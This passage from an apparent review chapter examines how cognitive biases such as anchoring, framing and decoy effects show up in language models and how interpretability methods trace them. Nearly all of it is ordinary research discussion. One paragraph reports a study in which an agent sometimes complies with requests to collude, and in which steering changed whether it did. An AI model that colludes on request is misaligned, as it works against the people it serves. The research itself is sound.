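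Such models would also allow a more direct test of Sun and colleagues' cues, because the researcher would know the weights before adding a cue. The researcher could copy activations from a run with a hedonic cue into a run with a functional one, at the layers that most affect the choice, and vary the price and quality of the premium product. If the cue changes the weights, the patch should make the model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. If the cue only adds a bonus, the patch should raise the premium product's logit by about the same amount at every price.

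## Anchoring and framing traced through the layers

For most of the anomalies so far, researchers have studied a model's choices or its activations, but seldom both. Anchoring and framing are exceptions. *Anchoring* is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, and *framing* is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. Several studies have followed these effects from layer to layer, so we can compare the psychological explanations with what happens inside a network.

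### Explanations of anchoring in people

In a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) uses this gap as a benchmark for language models.

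Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that sellers of bets do the same. Adjustment takes effort, and *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less. However, *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no evidence of adjustment in the standard experiment.

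In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed *selective accessibility* in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*. On this account, asking people whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor makes them consider whether the anchor could be the right answer. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether Germany's annual mean temperature is above or below 20°C. Someone who considers 20°C might think of hot summers, and those memories raise the estimate.

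Two other explanations are simpler. *Numeric priming* is the idea that a large number makes other large numbers come to mind more easily, whatever the question. *Scale distortion* is the idea that the anchor changes how people use the answer scale but not what they believe about the object. As evidence for scale distortion, *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* reports that estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds affects a later estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but rating its weight on a seven-point scale does not.

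Psychologists developed these explanations for people, so applying them to a network takes some translation. The last column below gives one possible translation.

| Explanation | What the anchor does | What a network might show |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Provides a starting point | An estimate that begins near the anchor and moves away over the layers, or over written reasoning |
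| Selective accessibility | Brings matching facts to mind | Different facts about the subject after high and low anchors |
| Numeric priming | Makes similar numbers easier to produce | A route from the number to the answer that bypasses facts about the subject |
| Scale distortion | Changes how the scale is used | The same internal estimate, converted into a different number |

### A slot machine and nine answers

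The most detailed study of anchoring inside language models is *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026). They turned 100 estimation questions from a collection of human anchoring studies into multiple-choice questions that the model must answer with a letter. One question has a correct answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. Its nine options include those three numbers and others between the anchors.

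Each prompt begins with a sentence about a slot machine that stops on the anchor number. In the matching control prompt, a string of Xs with the same token count replaces the anchor, so that every later word stays in the same position, as patching requires. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned version.

To measure behaviour, Owusu and colleagues weighted the nine values by the model's probabilities and calculated how far the average moved, as a share of the range of options. They averaged over 20 random orders of the options. After a high anchor, the base Qwen model's typical shift was 13.4%, which would be about four and a half days on the question about days.

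The circuit analysis needed a single score from the last position, so they used the logit difference

m = z(correct option) − z(anchor option).

If m is lower with the anchor than with the Xs, the anchor option has become more competitive. The researchers then checked whether questions with larger drops in m also had larger shifts in the average answer.

| Model | Shift in average answer (low / high anchor) | Change in m (low / high) | Rank correlation between the two (low / high) |
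|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | −11.2% / +13.4% | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned | −14.1% / +20.2% | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama base | −3.5% / +4.2% | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Llama instruction-tuned | −6.3% / +2.3% | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

All four models show anchoring on average, but m is an imperfect measure of it. In the instruction-tuned Llama, high anchors lowered m more than low anchors did but moved the average answer less, possibly because m also falls when a model becomes less confident in the correct answer. If the correct option's logit drops from 3 to 2 while the low and high options both stay at 1, m falls by 1 with either anchor, even though the low and high options remain equal. Comparing the logits of the low and high options would cancel out this loss of confidence.

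Anchoring in the instruction-tuned Qwen model also depends on the number of answer options. With nine options, the model moved towards both the high and low anchors on 66% of questions. With two, it did so on 2%, and high anchors lowered its average answer. The circuits described below are from the nine-option version of the task.

### Finding the connections that carry the anchor

Activation patching could test every connection between components, but each test would take a separate run. Owusu and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much a score would change if an activation changed slightly. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

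score(u → v) ≈ (u's output with the anchor − u's output with the Xs) · (gradient of −m at v's input).

A connection scores highly if the anchor changes what u sends and m is sensitive to what v receives. A gradient at one point can be misleading, so a refined version averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using attribution patching to find promising candidates and exact patching to confirm them.

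The confirmation here is a *faithfulness* test. The researchers kept the highest-scoring connections as a candidate circuit C and ran the control prompt. Inside the circuit they left the activations alone, and everywhere else they substituted those from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the anchor's effect that this prevents:

f(C) = (m with only C at control values − m with nothing at control values) / (m in the full control run − m with nothing at control values).

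A value of 1 means shielding these connections from the anchor is enough to restore the control result. A value above 1 means m ended up higher than in the control run.

Owusu and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The refined version scored 0.92 to 0.97 for connections (*edges*) but only 0.60 to 0.71 for components (*nodes*). This suggests that the anchor's effect depends on particular connections between components that also do other work. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) likewise found that, in vision-language models that judge the slant of a surface, switching off any single attention head left the answers clustered around a few anchor values.

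The results at 5% of the connections are more informative than the area scores, which may make the circuits look smaller than they are. A ranking that recovered nothing with 5% of the connections and everything with 10% would still score 0.925. Random sets of connections scored about 0.25 in most cases, which is the score for recovering nothing until more than half the connections are in place.

| Test | Circuit found for this test | Circuit from the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version of the model |
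|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor, Qwen base | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Low anchor, Qwen instruction-tuned | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Low anchor, Llama base | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Low anchor, Llama instruction-tuned | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| High anchor, Qwen base | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| High anchor, Qwen instruction-tuned | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| High anchor, Llama base | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| High anchor, Llama instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

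### Shared routes for high and low anchors

Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors share about two-thirds of their connections, and the scores are distributed almost identically across the layers. In the two base models, a circuit found with one anchor works about as well on the other. The circuits transfer less evenly in the instruction-tuned models. Qwen's low-anchor circuit recovers only 46% of the effect of high anchors, while its high-anchor circuit overshoots on low ones.

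This supports a common pathway for both directions, but both comparisons are between a number and a string of Xs, so some of the shared connections may respond to the presence of any number. Patching from a low-anchor prompt into a high-anchor prompt would isolate the connections that carry the number's size.

The circuits for the base and instruction-tuned versions share about 65% of their connections and lie at similar depths. Yet with low anchors, the instruction-tuned Qwen's circuit recovers only 29% of the effect in the base model, while the base model's own circuit recovers 92%. The overlap is nearly as large as that between the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits, so the number of shared connections doesn't predict whether a circuit will work elsewhere. The minority of connections that differ can matter most.

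Some of these failures may come from the ranking and not from the models. For low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuit found with high anchors recovers 81% of the effect, twice as much as the circuit found for that very test. The gradient method clearly missed a better set of the same size. (The next section takes up the problem of several circuits for one behaviour.)

In all four models, most of the selected connections run between attention heads. Connections to or from feed-forward networks make up a larger share of the circuits than of the whole model, but those between two feed-forward networks account for less than 1%. Attention may therefore carry the anchor while feed-forward networks transform it, although the scores don't show what any connection represents.

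### Why the studies disagree about depth

Qwen and Llama differ most in where the connections start. In Llama they are concentrated in the earlier layers and drop off sharply after the middle, while in Qwen they are more common from the middle onwards. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) had already described anchoring as a shallow effect.

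Huang and colleagues wrote 60 questions with a higher-or-lower comparison, like the one about African countries, and 40 that only mention an irrelevant number. For the comparison questions, they measured the strength of anchoring by dividing the gap between the median answers by the gap between the anchors. One question asks what the model would pay for a cinema ticket, with anchors of $12.13 and $21.22. Median answers of $13 and $17 would give 4/9.09, or 0.44. The usual human range is 0.4 to 0.6. They counted a question as anchored if the value was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant, with a separate threshold for irrelevant numbers. By these standards, eleven models were anchored on 22% to 61% of questions.

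To trace anchoring inside a model, they used ten anchored questions and a single model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They added random noise to the input vectors of important tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question. They then restored the original activation at one token and layer, and measured how far the next-token probabilities returned to normal. Restoring the anchor's activations brought the probabilities closer to normal only in layers before the middle ones.

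This result shows roughly when information leaves the anchor's position. Once attention has copied it to later positions, restoring the original tokens has little effect, even if the copied information still influences the answer in the last layers. The restoration also measures everything those tokens contribute, not just their pull towards a high or low number.

Owusu and colleagues' measure has a similar bias towards early layers. They assigned each connection to the layer where it starts, so one that runs from layer 5 to layer 25 counts towards layer 5. The concentration in Llama's early layers is therefore compatible with a late effect on the decision.

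Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Llama and found that early layers matter in it, even though they used different prompts, interventions and measures. The early pattern in Llama and the later pattern in Qwen came from the same method, so a difference in method can't explain the contrast, which suggests a real difference between the models.

But two networks could follow the same steps at different depths, so this need not be a difference in mechanism. Qwen might match answers to letters later than Llama does. Researchers could check by running the same analysis on a change that involves no anchor, such as replacing the subject of the question. If Qwen's connections again start later, the depth reflects how Qwen handles multiple-choice questions in general. Researchers could not have found the difference in depth from behaviour alone, since both models' answers move towards both anchors.

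### An attribution study that stops at the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's influence without looking at layers. The study used six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and divided each prompt into four fields: the scene with the wheel, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. It ran all 16 combinations of present and missing fields. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations of the other fields.

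Higher anchors usually raised the average estimate, as they do in people. In GPT-Neo-125M, however, the high anchor often raised the estimate even though its average contribution over the 101 possible answers was lower than the low anchor's. The two measures can differ for purely mathematical reasons, so this need not be a conflict between behaviour and mechanism. Adding the same amount to the log-probability of every answer changes the average contribution without changing the estimate. The estimate depends on how much the anchor favours high answers over low ones, which the average discards. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about internal mechanisms, so the study neither supports nor contradicts the results on depth.

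### Which explanation of anchoring fits

The slot-machine prompts contain no comparison question, so nothing leads the model to consider whether the anchor might be correct. Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility therefore doesn't easily explain the anchoring that Owusu and colleagues traced. Numeric priming explains it more easily, and would be expected to produce a shared pathway for high and low anchors.

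An even simpler possibility is that the model could be matching the number in the first sentence to the same number in the list, since the anchor is always one of the nine options. Some components, such as induction heads, detect such repeats by finding earlier occurrences of the current token. Removing the anchor from the options would test this. If the neighbouring values then became more likely, the effect would involve the size of the number; otherwise, the model would only have been matching text.

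Huang and colleagues asked comparison questions, and they see a parallel with selective accessibility because the words "higher" and "lower" had a strong early influence. But they did not examine which facts the model recalled about the subject. The model's answer to the comparison had almost no influence on its estimate, which counts against the idea that it relies on that answer. Selective accessibility doesn't require it to, because the theory holds that the recalled facts affect the estimate whatever the answer was. A direct test would be to patch activations at the subject of the second question from a high-anchor run into a low-anchor run.

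The evidence for adjustment is mixed. If models are anchored because they adjust too little, more effort should reduce anchoring. The two reasoning models fit this prediction, since they were anchored on only 22% and 25% of questions, but they also differ from the others in size and training. Without extra instructions, Llama was anchored on 35% of questions and Qwen on 40%. Asking them to think carefully raised these shares to 37% and 43%, and asking them to improve their first answer raised them to 38% and 48%. A prompt to set independent criteria before answering lowered Llama's share to 25%, but Qwen's was almost unchanged at 41%. None of the studies tested the most distinctive prediction of this account, that an estimate starts near the anchor and moves away.

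The results for irrelevant numbers favour numeric priming or plain text matching over the two main psychological explanations, but the results for comparison questions don't yet favour any explanation.

### How often a new frame changes the choice

Framing effects violate the rule, similar to procedure invariance, that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. The best-known frames describe an outcome as a gain or a loss. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that switching between gain and loss wording changed 32% of recommendations across seven models. In 92% of these changes, loss wording turned a "yes" into "uncertain" or an "uncertain"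 into "no".

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models using other kinds of frame. Their scenarios include moral dilemmas, medical triage and US Supreme Court cases, each with two possible decisions. One type of frame retells the scenario to favour certain values. Another describes the consequences of one option as immediate and those of the other as distant. The last makes one option more vivid, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". Every frame favours the option the model originally rejected.

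Rewording may also change a model's answer even when it adds no new emphasis, so the researchers compared the frames with simple paraphrases. The table shows how often the majority answer across repeated samples changed.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B: frame / paraphrase | Mistral 7B: frame / paraphrase | Qwen 2.5 7B: frame / paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
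| Time | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Vivid wording changed no more answers than a paraphrase did, so its effect looks like ordinary instability. Frames about values had the largest effect, but they may not always preserve the facts. In one scenario, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". In the reframed version, the sacrifice is the "singular, guaranteed path" to survival. A careful reader could treat that as new information, even though the scenario received the highest possible quality score.

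### The logit lens

Hwang and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find out where the choices diverge. This method multiplies the residual-stream vector from an earlier layer by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into logits, as if that layer were the last. If the logits for headphones A and B were 0.2 and 0.3 after layer 10, but 3 and 1 after layer 25, A's advantage would seem to have formed between those layers.

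For each scenario, Hwang and colleagues calculated how much the frame changed the lead of the model's original choice at every layer. They then compared scenarios where the choice flipped with those where it didn't. The gap between the two groups stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and grew sharply in the last few. With frames about values, small differences appeared from the middle layers onwards. The researchers conclude that framing acts mainly near the end of the network.

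The researchers sorted the scenarios by their final answers, so some gap at the final layer between those that flipped and those that didn't is almost guaranteed. A choice flips when the original option loses its lead, so the final logits should show a larger drop in the group that flipped. Only the layer where the gap begins is informative. The direction of the gap is also puzzling, because every flip should reduce the original option's lead, yet flips with a large change in the answer probabilities often moved the opposite way from flips with a small change.

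The lens can also miss earlier effects, so a gap that appears in late layers may still have an earlier cause. An intermediate layer may store the relevant information in a form that later layers can use but the output matrix can't decode. Because Hwang and colleagues applied the lens only at the position of the answer, it would not have detected changes in how the network represents the scenario.

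Like a probe, the logit lens only reads activations, so interventions provide stronger evidence. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) used both the lens and patching to study ambiguous words in Llama 3.2 3B. The lens showed an extreme difference between contexts in the late layers, but patching showed that earlier layers, from the middle onwards, also substantially affected the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies models that use a word after being told not to, also followed its logit-lens analysis with patching to get stronger evidence.

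Patching can also exaggerate the importance of late layers. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) points out that replacing a layer's whole output at the answer position overwrites a summary of most of the preceding computation. Near the end of the network, such a patch will transfer the answer regardless of what caused it.

### Changing the activations behind a framed choice

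Hwang and colleagues' attempt to reduce framing provides some evidence from intervention. They told the model to rely on its core values, added a steering vector for those values, and removed four directions along which frames about time and vividness most changed the activations. They did this about two-thirds of the way through the network. If v₁ to v₄ are the four directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the removal step is

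h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ.

In Llama, all three measures together cut the share of choices that flipped under frames about time from 30% to 13%. The share was still 13% without the steering vector, but it rose to 46% without the removal step. A general instruction to rely on values, with no change to the activations, lowered it only to 21%. The removed directions therefore probably carry some of the frame's influence at layer 22 of 32, well before the last five layers, where the logit-lens gap was concentrated. Removing them might also make answers steadier for reasons unrelated to framing.

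The logit lens also found words such as "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral when the frame was about time. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a human-like bias towards the present. But the frame adds words about urgency to the prompt, so the network would probably represent urgency whether or not urgency affected the choice.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) separates these two possibilities more clearly. The researchers gave a language-model agent requests to collude, worded as a gain, as a loss or neutrally. They then examined its activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. At layer 12, some features distinguished the wordings, but none distinguished agents that complied from those that refused. Features that tracked the decision appeared from layer 24 onwards, and most of them did not track the wording.

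The researchers predicted that adding the difference between the loss and neutral activations at layer 12 would make agents more likely to collude. It did not, although steering in other directions did change the decision. They suggest that the frame's effect builds up over the conversation, as the agent's early replies become part of its later prompts. In that case, a frame could change the agent's behaviour considerably without much effect on any single decision, and patching one forward pass would miss most of the effect.

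## Different mechanisms behind the same anomaly

Owusu and colleagues found that two different sets of connections in one Llama model could account for its response to low anchors. A mechanism is *identifiable* if the available evidence is enough to distinguish it from the others that could have produced the same behaviour. Choices alone are often not enough, and methods for looking inside a network can also leave more than one possible mechanism.

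### Smaller values or a smaller weight

Suppose option A scores 8 for quality and 4 for cheapness, while option B scores 4 for quality and 8 for cheapness. If both attributes have a weight of 1, each option totals 12. A sentence at the start of the prompt then makes quality count half as much. The network might halve the quality values, to 4 for A and 2 for B, and leave the weights alone. Or it might keep the values and halve the weight on quality. The totals are the same either way:

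A: (1 × 4) + 4 = (0.5 × 8) + 4 = 8

B: (1 × 2) + 8 = (0.5 × 4) + 8 = 10

Testing more menus can't distinguish a change in weights from a change in values, because a choice depends only on the product of the two, and halving either one halves the product for every option. Sun and colleagues could tell new weights from a fixed bonus by varying price and quality, but here both mechanisms produce the same choices however price and quality vary. They are still different theories. Under range normalisation, for example, the menu changes the values, whereas in the theory Sun and colleagues tested, a cue changes the weights.

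Activation patching could distinguish between these mechanisms. The researcher runs the model on the menu twice, once after the sentence about quality and once after a neutral sentence of the same length, then copies activations from the second run into the first.

| Copied from the neutral run | If the sentence halves the values | If the sentence halves the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A 8, B 10 | A 8, B 10 |
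| The activations that hold the quality values | A 12, B 12 | A 8, B 10 |
| The attention weights that later heads use to read them | A 8, B 10 | A 12, B 12 |

The intervention in the last row assumes that attention sets the weight on quality. It copies only the attention weights, because copying the heads' outputs would restore the tie under either mechanism.

Whether the values or the weight seem to have changed also depends on the layer examined. If the halving happens at layer 20, a researcher who examines layer 10 will find the quality values intact and conclude that the weight changed, while another who examines layer 30 will find smaller values. Both descriptions are accurate, so researchers need to name the layer when they make a claim about values or weights.

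The activations over the words "quality 8" may also hold a marker that quality matters less here, in which case copying them would remove the marker along with the value. One check is to keep the sentence and ask a different question, such as how far apart the two quality scores are. An answer of 2 would suggest that the network has only the halved values, while 4 would mean that it still has access to the original ones.

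### Anderson's argument about mental images

The psychologist John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved that the problem is general. Psychologists were then arguing about whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as abstract statements about what the images contain. Anderson concluded that nobody could tell which was right from behaviour alone.

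He divides a model of the mind into an encoding E, which turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a process T, which transforms that representation, and a decoding D, which turns the result into a response. Suppose that a rival theory uses different representations. A function f converts each original representation into exactly one of the rival's, and f⁻¹ converts it back. The rival can then reproduce every response with the processes

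T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ f⁻¹,

where the function on the right applies first. T* converts the rival's representation into the original form, applies T and converts the result back. If each step takes as long as the matching step in the original model, the response times agree too. In the example above, f halves the quality value and f⁻¹ doubles it, so a weight of 0.5 on the original values becomes a weight of 0.5 × 2 = 1 on the halved ones.

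Anderson illustrated the proof with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture-like model, a grid of filled squares rotates in small steps until the letter is upright. In the other model, a list of statements describes the letter's lines and their angles to an axis, and the angles change in equally small steps. Both models give the same answers and take longer when the letter is further from upright.

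In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories, and argued that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. For example, a model that stores quality only as "high" or "low" might treat 8 and 7 as the same, and no f⁻¹ can recover the difference. It would therefore be indifferent between options that a more precise model tells apart. Anderson's proof excludes such cases by requiring the rival to preserve every distinction, so part of the dispute is about how often real theories meet this condition.

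Anderson considered other criteria for narrowing the choice, including simplicity and efficiency. Some experiments suggested that people match complicated pictures as quickly as simple ones but take longer over complicated verbal material. A model with a single format for both could reproduce this only by processing verbal material below its capacity, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". He thought such arguments might establish whether people use one format or two, but not what the formats are.

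*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* considers rival computer programs that behave identically, and concludes that only evidence about the states between input and output can favour one of them. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the main such evidence was relative complexity, such as how much longer people take over harder versions of a task. Direct observation of the brain would be better evidence. Anderson accepted that it could settle the matter in principle, but in 1978 no neuroscientist had seen anything like a picture or a statement in the brain. Artificial neural networks remove this obstacle because researchers can observe their internal states directly.

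Anderson thought theories were still testable despite his proof. If a model makes a wrong prediction, that counts against the model and all its equivalents. A decoy effect can rule out a whole family of random utility models in this way.

### Five explanations to rule out

A language model can show a choice anomaly for reasons that no human theory covers. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a paper about using language models to explain human decisions, Wang (2026) points out that one pattern of risky choice may fit risk aversion, loss aversion, attention, heuristics or noise. Wang asks researchers to name the weaker explanations their design leaves open and show how the evidence excludes them. The same standard can apply to explanations of a model's own choices.

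| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Use invented products, numbers and wording | The anomaly fades as the problem becomes less familiar |
| Instruction tuning | Test the model before and after tuning with the same method | The anomaly appears only after tuning |
| Output probability | Let a common string and a rare one stand for the same answer | The model favours the common string whatever it stands for |
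| Labels and order | Show every combination of labels and positions | The choice follows the label or the position |
| Inference about the user | Tell the model that a random draw produced the cue | The anomaly disappears |

### Imitation of people and of textbooks

If models copied human judgements, they should make the same mistakes as people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 types of judgement about two independent causes of one effect. Once the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. Suppose each cause occurs half the time and produces the effect 80% of the time when present, and nothing else produces it. If the effect occurs, the second cause is certain when the first is absent, but only about 55% likely when the first is present.

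The study gave no such figures, so there were no exact right answers, but the direction of the change was clear. The students' estimates fell by only about 10 percentage points, while most models' estimates fell much more. The students also let the presence of one cause affect their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect. Most models correctly treated the two causes as independent.

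Dettki and colleagues also replaced meaningful names, such as "interest rates", with random strings of ten characters. Most models still differed from people in the same ways. Adding irrelevant text shrank the drop for many models on the first test, making them more like people, but reasoning step by step largely restored the drop.

These results count against the idea that models copy how ordinary people judge, but models could still be imitating textbooks, which explain how to reason about two causes correctly. Wang lists reproducing textbook accounts and published experiments among the weaker explanations, and random names may not prevent this if the structure of the problem is still recognisable. For a decoy effect, a stronger control would test a prediction that few texts mention. Range normalisation implies that a more distant decoy should have a larger effect, and we wouldn't expect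 this from a model that had only learned that decoys help the option they resemble.

### Where in training a bias comes from

*Instructed to Bias*, which adapted the best-known decoy experiment for language models, also compared base models with instruction-tuned versions on the *certainty effect*. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, but a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. The second problem multiplies both chances by four, so someone who follows expected utility theory would choose the same prize both times. The bias score is the increase in the share of answers in which the model picks the $3,000 option when it becomes certain.

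The score was 0 for the base version of GPT-3, 0.24 for an instruction-tuned version and 0.67 for one with further training on human feedback. Tuning raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29. Tuning did not consistently increase the decoy effect. When the decoy was meant to help the more expensive product, tuning raised Mistral's score from 0.03 to 0.24 but lowered T5's from 0.02 to −0.18.

Part of the increase in the certainty effect may come from how it was measured. The researchers read the tuned models' choices from generated text, but determined the base models' choices by comparing the probabilities of set answers. A base model that doesn't follow the question may also answer almost at random and score close to 0, whatever tendencies it has.

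In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or instruction tuning matters more to a model's biases. They tuned the base versions of OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both models' instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If instruction data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, and if pretraining did, models with the same base should.

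The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues used a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly distinct and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.10 when they grouped the models by base, 0.03 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.01 for random groups. Most models also kept their base model's direction on the certainty effect, which was positive for T5 and negative for OLMo. The general pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

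A score of 0.10 still means the groups overlap heavily. Random seeds also mattered. The bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original tuned model at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that the pretraining text alone caused the difference. Itzhak and colleagues tuned OLMo and T5 by training only a small set of added weights, which may preserve more of the base model's behaviour than full tuning would.

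The two studies are compatible, because pretraining could create a tendency that shows up only after tuning has taught the model to answer questions. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias, but they inferred it from behaviour and did not look for it inside the networks.

Different anomalies may also have different origins. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave older models a set of classic questions. The more advanced of these models gave more human-like answers to six questions about preferences, from one for Claude 2 to four for Claude 3 Opus. They also gave more correct answers to ten questions about beliefs, from two for Gemini 1.0 Pro to all ten for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback explains the human-like preferences, but they did not test this. A general tendency to imitate people would not easily explain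 why answers became more human-like on preferences but less so on beliefs.

Even if we knew the anomaly's origin for certain, its mechanism would still be uncertain. A network could learn from pretraining either to halve the quality values or to halve the weight on quality.

### Common answers, labels and positions

A language model's bias towards common text can be strong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same. McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was likely.

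A model might set a selling price of $10 for a bet worth $8.33 because it overvalues the bet, or because it favours common numbers such as 10. Multiplying every payoff by 1.2 would separate the two explanations. The bet would then be worth $10, so a model that overprices by a fixed proportion should set a price of $12, while one that favours common numbers may still set a price of $10.

Labels and positions need a similar check. Researchers usually show the options in every order and average the choice rates, as *Instructed to Bias* did. But averaging rates doesn't fully remove the effect of position. Suppose a model's preference for A adds 1 to A's logit lead over B, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's logit. The model then chooses A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when B does, for an average of 55%. Without the position effect, it would choose A 73% of the time.

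Suppose that adding a third option reduces the advantage of coming first from 3 to 1. A's rates against B become 88% and 50%, and the average rises to 69%. This looks like a decoy effect, although the preference for A hasn't changed. Averaging the logit differences before converting them to probabilities avoids the problem, because the average is 1 in both cases.

### When the cue is a hint

In one anchoring question, Itzhak and colleagues ask a model whether it intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget to some purpose, and then how much it would allocate. The model could reasonably take 74% as a hint about what is normal, unless it is told that the number was drawn at random. Owusu and colleagues told models this in their slot-machine prompts, and the models' answers still moved towards the anchor, so inference about the user is an unlikely explanation for that result.

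For decoys, the experimenter could tell the model that a computer picked the third option at random from a catalogue. This would remove any suggestion that the user included it for a reason. But the model could still use the decoy as evidence about A's worth, as Howes and colleagues describe, so an effect that persisted despite the instruction could be reasonable.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Cognitive Bias in Large Language Models* (2023) that some apparent biases in models are reasonable responses, while others are real errors that developers should correct. *Instructed to Bias* includes a question that shows why the two can be hard to tell apart: "All diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so are some diamonds transparent?" The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. A model that accepts it because of knowledge about diamonds has made a logical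 mistake, but outside a logic test people usually want to know whether a conclusion is true.

This defence is only convincing if the supposedly irrelevant information is useful in the situations where a model is usually used. If the defence is right, the effect should also shrink when the prompt makes clear that the information is useless. Valkanova and Yordanov warned hiring models about the decoy effect and the effect remained, which counts against the defence in that case. The test wasn't decisive, because a model can be warned about decoys without being told that the third candidate carries no information about the other two.

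### Many circuits in one small network

Internal evidence can rule out some of these explanations, but the methods used to analyze it may support several incompatible accounts of the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

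A neural network can compute XOR from simpler steps in many ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another checks whether only the left input is on or only the right one. The outputs are identical, but the neurons in the middle represent different things in each case.

Méloux and colleagues switched off every possible combination of neurons and connections. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

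As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least for up to four functions. This is some reason for optimism about language models, which do far more than four things.

These were toy networks, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a few connections that don't affect the output. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would need to show why the problem should disappear in them.

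### When any algorithm fits any network

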